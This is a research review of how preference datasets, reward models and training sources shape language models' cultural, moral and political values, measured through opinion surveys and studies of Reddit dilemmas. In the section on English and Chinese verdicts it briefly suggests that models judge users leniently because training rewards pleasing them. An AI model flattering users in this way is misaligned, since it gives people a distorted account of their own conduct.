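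Some evidence suggests that judges' tastes carry over from one subject to another. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people, and that the same set works across topics. If someone's taste in cooking advice is partly a general taste for, say, directness, their labels on cooking answers could influence how directly a model talks about care homes. There are much weaker grounds for thinking those labels would influence whether the model recommends a care home.

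Even if a reward model does learn preferences on subjects outside its training prompts, the language model trained with it may not adopt them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found that Starling, an open reward model, ranked countries much as Americans do in polls, but the rankings of the language model trained with it correlated poorly with Starling's. If this holds more widely, a reward model's preferences about elder care would have little effect unless the later training prompts also covered the subject.

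Training on apparently neutral material can shift a model's politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and the models tended to lean left. Neither view of prompts fully explains this. The labels are supposed to mark what is true, so a different group of careful judges should have produced much the same ones. The lean more likely comes from which facts the datasets cover, how they word true and false statements, or what the models had learned in pretraining. Similarly, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that choosing which pairs to keep from a large preference dataset, without changing any labels, can alter a model's traits.

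Changing the prompts while keeping the same judge measurably affects a model's skill, usually by about a point on a broad average and sometimes by much more on a single ability. The evidence on values is less direct. Reversing the labels on contested questions can change a model's stance a great deal, but the one attempt to transfer opinions through neutral questions found no reliable effect. None of these experiments gave the same judges two sets of ordinary prompts, one neutral and one contested, and then compared the trained models' values. Without that comparison, it remains uncertain how much Zhihu's users influence a model trained on *COIG-P*, since they helped decide whether it would see questions about elderly parents but had no say in which answers it learned to prefer.

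## Which values show up when datasets and reward models are measured?

Researchers who can't trace how a Zhihu question or a Reddit vote affected training can still examine the results. They can sort a dataset's text by the values it touches on, check which opinions a reward model scores highest, or give a finished model the questionnaires pollsters give people.

### Values in the text of a dataset

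*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three public datasets. hh-rlhf contains the comparisons made by Anthropic's hired annotators. WebGPT Comparisons comes from an early OpenAI model that searched the web, and most of its questions come from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five. Alpaca GPT-4 consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

The researchers derived seven categories of values from papers in philosophy and ethics journals. Five annotators from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf. On 200 texts that all five labeled, their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small language model was trained on their labels to classify the rest of hh-rlhf. The last column below gives the model's F1 score for each category, out of a maximum of 1. The score is high only if the model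 finds most of the texts that belong in the category and adds few that don't.

| Value | What it covers | Share of annotated texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Facts for immediate practical use | 37.0% | 0.83 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Deeper understanding | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| Duty and accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Civility and tolerance | Conduct toward other people | 7.6% | 0.81 |
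| Empathy and helpfulness | Emotional support, compassion | 6.1% | 0.63 |
| Well-being and peace | Physical and mental health, security | 5.9% | 0.65 |
| Justice and rights | Rights of people and animals | 3.1% | 0.88 |

The classifier was right about 80% of the time on texts it hadn't seen, and 84% of the time when people checked 500 of its results. Its high score for justice is less certain than it looks, because a fifth of the annotated texts were set aside for testing and only about 40 of those would have been about justice.

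Applied to the full datasets, it gave these shares for the two most common values and the rarest:

| Value | hh-rlhf, chosen | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

WebGPT's 78% is unsurprising for data from a subreddit where people ask how things work. Its 0.04% for justice is about eight of 19,578 texts, and a classifier that is wrong one time in five can't reliably distinguish eight such texts from several dozen.

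Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent civic and social values, which might leave models poorly prepared for situations that require them. This concern about coverage is reasonable, but the audit provides almost no evidence about which answers the labels favor. In hh-rlhf, the values appear in almost identical shares in the chosen and rejected texts. Both texts in a pair begin with the same conversation, and the classifier handles at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so it may often miss the part where they differ. For WebGPT, the researchers used the first answer to each question whether or not people had preferred it, and Alpaca GPT-4 has no rejected answers.

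The categories also don't show which side an answer takes. In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer suggests redefining the word "woman". The annotators labeled this exchange as civility and tolerance, although they considered the answer harmful and cited it as a reason to audit such data.

### Do the labels record preferences?

Studying the labels would fill this gap if the labels express what annotators prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

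Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in preference data by finding annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One participant in PRISM, the international collection of conversations, rated an identical reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM, 20% had ratings that differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

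The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with that rate. The rating scale, unlike random removal, might explain why consistent annotators see more harm, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the consistent half contains many such people, filtering removes tolerant annotators along with careless ones, and a model trained on the remaining labels may decline more requests. The filter would then change whose preferences the dataset encodes, though it probably wouldn't single out a demographic group, because annotators'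 demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that statistical models can already estimate how noisy each annotator is. They answer that researchers should drop the label when an annotator has no opinion, but ask a better question when the annotator's opinion depends on the wording. They recommend repeating a few items for each annotator, which adds little expense. Repetition can't reveal annotators who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways, so they also suggest testing for differential item functioning, as exam makers do.

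They also concede that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than giving an abstract opinion, and that nobody knows yet whether their filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust single ratings on contested subjects, but a much weaker reason to distrust labels that rank working code above broken code.

### The opinions of reward models

A reward model turns many labels into one set of scores, so it is easier to examine than the labels themselves. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers of demographic groups. The human answers came mainly from OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 groups (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*). Elle used 493 of the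 questions.

The reward model scores each possible answer to a question as if it were a chatbot's reply. Dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, like the results of a poll. The alignment between a reward model and a group is then

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − D(model's shares, group's shares) / D_max]

where Q is the set of questions, D is a distance between two sets of shares, and D_max is the largest value that D can take. Identical shares on every question give an alignment of 1.

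For answers with a natural order, D is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one set of shares into the other. Moving everyone by one answer counts as 1. Suppose a poll asks whether adult children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone.

| | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
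| Reward model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The running totals are 40, 70 and 90% for the group and 10, 40 and 80% for the model. Adding the gaps gives a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. With four answers the maximum distance is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77.

A model that gave every answer 25% would do better, with a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. A high score can therefore mean either that a model shares a group's opinions or that it hardly distinguishes between the answers.

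Elle found that the level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, where Elle used a different distance measure, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. The ranking of groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizens and noncitizens.

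The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with less formal education, people with incomes below $30,000, and those who chose "Other" as their political party. Some religious groups and people with extreme political views were among the worst matched. This ranking may reflect shared opinions, but the four-way example suggests that a reward model that scores all the answers about equally would produce the same ranking if poorer people's answers are spread more evenly and strong ideologues' answers are concentrated at the ends.

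Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward a group by using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a preceding question and answer about group membership. The effects were small, from 0.06 to 0.15 on a standardized scale, and most models matched the groups better without steering. Elle writes that there were almost no statistically significant effects but also reports p < 0.001 for all three methods. In both passages, Elle reports that steering changed little. With thousands of comparisons, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant.

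### Surveys of finished models

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to study language models, using the probability a model gives to each answer. The table shows alignment scores from their 2023 study for two OpenAI models, one only pretrained and one also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.77 | 0.66 |
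| Moderate | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The model trained with human feedback matched every group less well, and the match fell most for conservatives and poorer people. This was partly because the model was too certain. text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden, while Democrats disagree with each other. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the range of views within those groups.

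Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. It contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Similarity here is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

For each answer, p is the model's share, q is the country's share and m is their average. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and the country have no answer in common.

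One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The Anthropic model in the study assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose. Treating these as the only two answers gives the model a similarity of about 0.55 with the United States, 0.49 with Turkey and 0.22 with Russia.

Jensen–Shannon ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a group says "definitely", a model that always says "probably" and one that always says "definitely not" both get a similarity of 0. With the Wasserstein distance, they get 0.67 and 0. The parent-care example scores 0.67 with Jensen–Shannon instead of 0.77, so numbers from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA can't be compared directly. Even two GlobalOpinionQA scores may not be comparable if they use different selections of questions, as *Training-Free Cultural Alignment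 of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns about its own results.

Averaged over all the questions, the Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond brought them closer to that country's answers, but sometimes exaggerated its views. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the model assigned 0.8% to "unacceptable" by default and 73.9% when answering as a Russian. About 31% of Russians gave that answer.

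### What newer models do

Prompting a model in a population's language still brings its answers only a little closer to that population's. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions, asked in seven languages, with those of people in 13 countries. With plain English questions, the distance between a model's answers and the matching population's was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced that distance.

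| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction usually worked best, but even the largest improvements reduced the distance by only about a fifth. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on trust in institutions and democracy.

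In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) got better results by asking models to estimate the share of a country's people who would choose each answer. The four models they tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, generally placed 40 countries near their latest survey positions, though their estimates were several years out of date. The models also understated how much countries had changed and rarely reproduced reversals.

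This tests a model's knowledge of a country. A model could predict Egyptian survey results accurately and still give an Egyptian user the same advice about an elderly father that it gives an American user.

Studies of models' own leanings still find American values, even in models from elsewhere. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models questions on morality and reported that U.S. values persist in the Chinese ones. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the point a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, though the difference between two languages can shrink or reverse when the topic changes.

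### When the format changes the result

All these surveys assume that a model would give much the same answers if the questions were presented slightly differently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

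Leaving out a neutral answer can also create an apparent preference. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy without a neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. A forced choice might still reveal a slight leaning that the neutral answer hides, but it can't show that the model would act on that leaning when it has other options.

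The steering result is less convincing. When asked to answer as people from particular countries, the models were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A better prompt reduced this to 1.9. But each model gave essentially one answer per question, while a country's position is an average over many people, and averages differ less than individuals do. So a real Brazilian might also be much farther from Brazil's average than that average is from Mexico's.

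Comparing a model's survey answers with people's is fairer when the model is sampled repeatedly. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models and measured the average squared difference between their answers and each country's. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, it differed from Americans by 0.188 if it always chose the likeliest next word, but by 0.022 over many random samples. Depending on the method, the model's gap from Americans could be larger than the gap between Germany and Iran, or about as small as the gap between two Western countries.

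A model can also match people on each question but combine the answers unrealistically. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may tend to hold traditional views on mothers working, and Libovický checked whether the same answers go together in models. Mistral's best setup differed from Americans by 1.62 on this measure, while no two of the human populations differed by more than 0.95. Libovický recommends letting models reason, taking dozens of samples and reporting several distances.

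Another way to get more stable results is to ask the model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, as Daryani and colleagues did. They cite earlier work in which estimates from differently worded prompts had correlations above 0.96. But this method is more stable because it measures what the model knows about a population instead of the model's own answers.

Khan and colleagues still see some value in surveys of models, and recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and deliberately try to break their own findings. Some results have passed such checks. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled answers, and their main findings held. Elle found that reward models ranked answers consistently across many formats, but tested this on only one question.

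### Where does a match come from?

Even when a model's answers to a particular set of questions reliably match a group's, that group may not have supplied the training data. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched educated liberals, and that the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT were mostly young and had college degrees. They did not conclude that the workers were the source of the match, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

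The comparison groups also limit the answer. Many of those workers were Southeast Asian, but OpinionQA covers only people in the United States. If the workers lived in the Philippines, for example, the closest match would still be some group of Americans.

The answers from Anthropic's model were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries. Its annotators were mostly North American, but Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, which suggests that the annotators were not the source of the match. It could instead have come from pretraining on mostly English text or from supervised fine-tuning, which had the larger effect on stance in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

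A model's answers can even match a group's values without that group's influence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described all countries as close to the middle of nearly every cultural scale. A country whose people are near the middle will therefore look well represented, regardless of who wrote the training data. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to one cultural questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American ones, but this is little evidence that Chinese annotators trained GPT-4.

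A match between a model's answers and a group's views is useful for predicting who will find the model's answers familiar and who will often disagree with them. To trace the match to forum voters, exam writers or annotators, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on data from different sources and compare their answers.

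## How does the choice of source change a model's behaviour in different cultures?

The studies that come closest to training identical models on different sources usually change the prompts, the answers and the judges together, and some change the language too.

### Released models before and after training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* compares nine open models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, including versions before and after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers used the models as released, so they couldn't vary one part of the training at a time.

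One test uses transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gives hints, and the model has to name the secret word. With pretraining alone, Mistral guessed correctly about 8% of the time in every dialect. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations, raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference training changed accuracy much less. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point after pretraining to as much as 17 in the later Mistral models.

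A comparison across languages provides clearer evidence about the effect of a data source. Zephyr and Starling started from the same pretrained Mistral model. Zephyr's developers fine-tuned it on UltraChat, which is 99.9% English. Starling's fine-tuning data included ShareGPT, where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. Zephyr became significantly worse at finding answers in a passage in six of nine languages, while Starling improved in most of them.

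The researchers couldn't examine all of Starling's data, but they examined the similar mixture used to train another model, Tülu. Although Tülu's developers wanted an English assistant, 13% of the examples weren't in English, and more than four-fifths of those came from ShareGPT. People who chatted with ChatGPT in Korean or Spanish probably improved these models in languages other than English, even though they hadn't judged any answers. But only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and all four chat models got worse at the task in that language.

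The researchers also used 245 questions from international opinion surveys. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before fine-tuning and preference training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. The models also moved toward American opinion relative to Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Changes in question format can shift such scores, so a few points in one model would be weak evidence, but the other models showed similar trends. Three of the four chat models were trained on GPT-4's preference labels, so the shift doesn't require American annotators, though GPT-4 had learned from people's feedback.

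### Subreddits that disagree

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, trained models on preferences from communities with different tastes. They collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups, using the same timing rule as SHP. They put the subreddit's name before each prompt during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and trained other models without the names for comparison.

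GPT-4 then predicted which answer in each pair would get more upvotes in the subreddit. In the table, 50% would mean the name made no difference.

| Group of subreddits | Model given the name beats model without it | Wrong name beats right name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

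The last column is the cleaner test because the model and question stay the same and only the name changes. The wrong name hurt most in politics, where one would expect communities to disagree about values.

For example, a user of r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The model without subreddit names recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC, among others. The model given the subreddit's name suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News.

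A model might already have learned from pretraining what American conservatives read, so this answer alone doesn't prove that the votes had an effect. But adding the names during supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference in most groups. The advantage appeared after preference training, which suggests that comparing popular comments with less popular ones contributed to it.

Human raters also preferred the model with names, by 46.5% to 37.1% across eight subreddits and by 50.6% to 27.6% for r/Conservative. But the raters were predicting what a community would upvote, and 42% of them were new to the subreddit they judged. The raters and GPT-4 may both have rewarded a stereotype of conservatives rather than what r/Conservative's users would choose.

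Each subreddit's users supplied the prompts, the answers and the votes, so the training data varied all three at once. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the differences in the models' behaviour. Kumar and colleagues found that the subreddit's name helped less when a program could guess it from the question. A model trained on an ordinary mixture of forums might therefore learn to give the answers conservatives prefer to questions that sound conservative, even if the questions aren't labelled by forum.

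### Native speakers as judges

The subreddit study used only English. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about Chinese, Arab, Japanese and other cultures. Most came from existing datasets, but native speakers wrote 646 new ones after looking through forums, including Reddit and Zhihu, for posts about culture shock.

Nine models answered the questions, and native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fit their culture. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question became a preference pair. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to new questions before and after DPO training on these pairs, comparing them with answers written by people. The table shows the average scores.

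| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average score rose, but some of the scores within them fell. Mistral dropped from 3.03 to 2.43 on questions about specifically Chinese things, and Qwen from 2.37 to 1.90 on Japanese language and proverbs. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already know something about a culture but can't make up for missing knowledge. Mistral fits this explanation, but Llama fits it less well because it had the second-lowest starting score for each of the three cultures and gained the most in all of them.

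Guo and colleagues also trained the models on a translated part of UltraFeedback, which has general questions and labels from GPT-4. On Chinese culture, Llama scored 4.16 with UltraFeedback and 4.89 with *CARE*, but on Arab culture the scores were nearly equal, at 3.88 and 3.87. The two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and judges, so the gains from *CARE* don't show how much its native judges contributed.

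A more informative comparison in *CARE* uses MAPO, a method that takes its preference signal from the model itself instead of the annotators. Averaged over the four models and three cultures, the score was 4.19 before training, 4.46 with MAPO on *CARE*, and 4.57 with DPO on the native speakers' ratings. MAPO therefore achieved about 70% of DPO's gain without those ratings. This is only a rough estimate because the training methods also differ, but it suggests that the questions about the culture account for much of the benefit.

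Whether a source improves or damages a model's answers about a culture also depends on the stage of training at which developers use it. When the researchers used *CARE* for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training, Qwen's score on Chinese culture fell from 7.29 to 5.40.

In an experiment that varied mainly the subject of the questions, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on pairs about its users' own culture, foreign cultures, or a mixture of the two, using the same number of pairs each time. The mixture gave the best results on both Chinese and Arab culture. A developer building an assistant for Egypt may therefore get better results by including some questions about other countries, such as Germany.

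*CARE* reveals little about contested values because it excludes sensitive subjects by design, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. It keeps questions like whether Chinese people enjoy stinky tofu, where a good answer can say that some do and some don't. This selection helped the judges agree closely, but it also means that higher scores mostly show better knowledge of a culture rather than more agreement with what its people think is right.

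### Am I the Asshole?

The popular subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, provides a more direct test of values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) mention a post by someone who wouldn't pay for a brother's graduate school, a case close to the loan example.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the verdicts that commenters can give: the poster is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story lacks necessary information. Other users vote on these comments, and *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) notes the risk that early votes influence later ones. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of 32,000 of these dilemmas with 625,000 judgments. Voters were divided on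 a substantial share of the dilemmas.

Russo and colleagues therefore compared models with the full spread of commenters' verdicts. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, they asked a model for as many verdicts as there were human ones, and calculated

gap = |share of people who find the behavior acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that do|

If 55% of commenters accept the refusal to pay for graduate school, and the model accepts it in 90% of its verdicts, the gap between them is 0.35. Across all dilemmas, the average gap was 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. A panel of different models had a slightly smaller gap, at 0.22. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' gap rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable".

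Part of this rise is unavoidable for any model with firm opinions. A model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree, but 0.45 when 55% do. The result still matters because users are more likely to ask for advice about a dilemma that divides people than about one with an obvious answer.

The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared in both top-ten lists, so the models mostly repeated the forum's common reasons and left out its rarer ones.

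Russo and colleagues note that language models train extensively on Reddit, including this subreddit. This training evidently isn't enough to make a model reproduce the forum's range of verdicts. To keep models from recalling a thread, the researchers rewrote each post and kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini no longer identified as coming from the subreddit. These dilemmas may be unusual, so the exact gaps might not apply to the whole forum.

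### The same story in English and Chinese

The comparison with Reddit shows how models differ from one group of mostly English-speaking commenters. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) extended this comparison to Chinese in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They used 847 stories from the subreddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions, translated both sets, and asked 13 models whether the writer was in the wrong.

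The models were more lenient than people. With everything in English, they blamed the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit stories on average, while Reddit commenters did so in 53.6%. For the Chinese stories, the figures were 29.7% and 50%. The models may be more lenient because their training rewards pleasing the user, whereas a Reddit commenter has little reason to please the poster.

The table averages the published results for five American and five Chinese models. It leaves out a French model and two American ones that couldn't reason in Chinese when told to.

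| Share of stories in which the model blames the writer | Reddit stories, in English | Reddit stories, in Chinese | Chinese stories, in English | Chinese stories, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 36.7% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Chinese models | 40.1% | 28.4% | 34.6% | 27.5% |

The Chinese models were slightly harsher than the American ones in English and slightly more lenient in Chinese. Changing the language moved the Chinese models by 7 to 12 points, which is more than the difference between the two countries' models in either language. Individual models varied a lot, though. On the Reddit stories, Baidu's Ernie fell by 24 points in Chinese, while another Chinese model, GLM, rose by almost 6.

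In one Reddit story, a couple takes in the wife's sister and her husband, who have lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts. The wife asks the guests to stop showering together because it makes her own husband uncomfortable. In English, a model's verdict was that she was wrong to place an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, the verdict was in her favour, on the grounds that homeowners can set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". The story never mentions China. Li and colleagues chose this case because it shows a large shift, so it isn't typical.

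To find the cause of such shifts, they also paired English stories with Chinese reasoning and vice versa. For nine models, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of blame by about 7 points, while changing the language of the story moved it by about 3.5.

That ratio measures how harsh a model is overall, not how many people would get a different verdict. On the Reddit stories, changing either language reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. When the story's language changes, reversals in the two directions mostly cancel out, so the overall share of blame moves less even though individual users still get different verdicts.

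The instruction used to control the reasoning told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so some of the effect may also come from playing a Chinese person. When the researchers asked for Chinese output but English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Translation may contribute too. The average shift toward leniency on the Reddit stories was 2.6 points with Google Translate as the translator and 5.6 with a language model, though this difference could be due to chance.

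The study did not ask Chinese readers to judge the Reddit stories or Reddit users to judge the Chinese ones. So it shows that language changes a model's verdict, but not that the verdict in Chinese is any closer to the views of people in China. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) cites research with a similar result, in which models emphasized different moral concerns across eight languages.

### Could something other than preference data explain the differences?

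Pretraining text is the strongest rival explanation for differences in cultural knowledge. *CARE* includes tests of models from the Swallow family, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with further pretraining and fine-tuning on Japanese text. That training raised Llama's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 5.69. Preference training on *CARE* then added only 0.32. The same preference pairs added 0.48 to ordinary Llama's score, which remained far behind.

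Pretraining can also explain some of a model's opinions. *Unintended Impacts* tested models on 554 questions about countries from r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. Models built on the same pretrained model ranked countries similarly, even after different fine-tuning and preference training. This is evidence against preference data as the source of those opinions, although few preference datasets are likely to ask about flags. The result may differ for questions on which a dataset has many labels.

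The language of a prompt affects which parts of this knowledge a model uses. In *CARE*, models generally answered questions about a culture better in its own language than in English, especially for Chinese culture. Guo and colleagues suggest that the advantage was smaller for everyday matters because people rarely write down what everyone around them knows, while foreigners ask about it in English. For example, English web searches gave better results than Chinese ones on whether Chinese cinemas show trailers after the time printed on the ticket.

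A developer's home country can affect how its model handles different cultures, through the data used to train it. Among the larger models in *CARE*, China's DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.16 on Chinese culture and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.73. On Arab culture they were almost level, at 8.04 and 8.05. DeepSeek also led on Japanese culture, by 8.45 to 8.27, so its lead wasn't limited to its home culture. GPT-4o was also the judge, which might have raised its own scores.

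Company policy and law could also matter, but their effects are harder to assess because none of these studies varied either. In another case from Li and colleagues, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every thread about a controversial public figure to avoid arguments. A model's English answer described this as possible censorship and blamed the administrator. Its Chinese answer found no fault and said that social media management in China emphasizes "maintaining a clean cyberspace", a phrase that resembles official language about the internet. The model could have learned it from Chinese news during pretraining, from preference data that companies screened to comply with the law, or from rules its developer wrote.

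Law is a less likely explanation for the verdict on the shared shower, since China's rules for chatbots don't cover such disputes. To separate policy from the other causes, researchers could compare one model before and after its developer's fine-tuning, in both languages, on political and private disputes. If policy is the main cause, fine-tuning should change its answers mostly on political disputes. A change on both kinds would suggest that the training data has a broader effect.

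### Preferences that ordinary sampling hides

If preference data does contribute, developers could recruit more varied judges, but this helps only if the answers are varied too.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models supply enough variety. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One answer came directly from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

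Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For example, if a prompt asks for ideas on redecorating a living room, an answer at the security end recommends durable, practical furniture, while one at the self-expression end emphasizes personal style.

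Participants' choices spread widely over both dimensions in every country. The 21 models answered the same prompts in English and almost always favoured secular values and self-expression. The researchers calculate that this matches the preferences of 41% of participants. The other 59% wouldn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the average participant was near the middle and many were presumably just across the midpoint of one dimension. But no model typically fell on the other side of either midpoint.

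This uniformity limits what judges can express. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and the model offers a reply based on religious faith 5% of the time. The chance that four independent samples include at least one such reply is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

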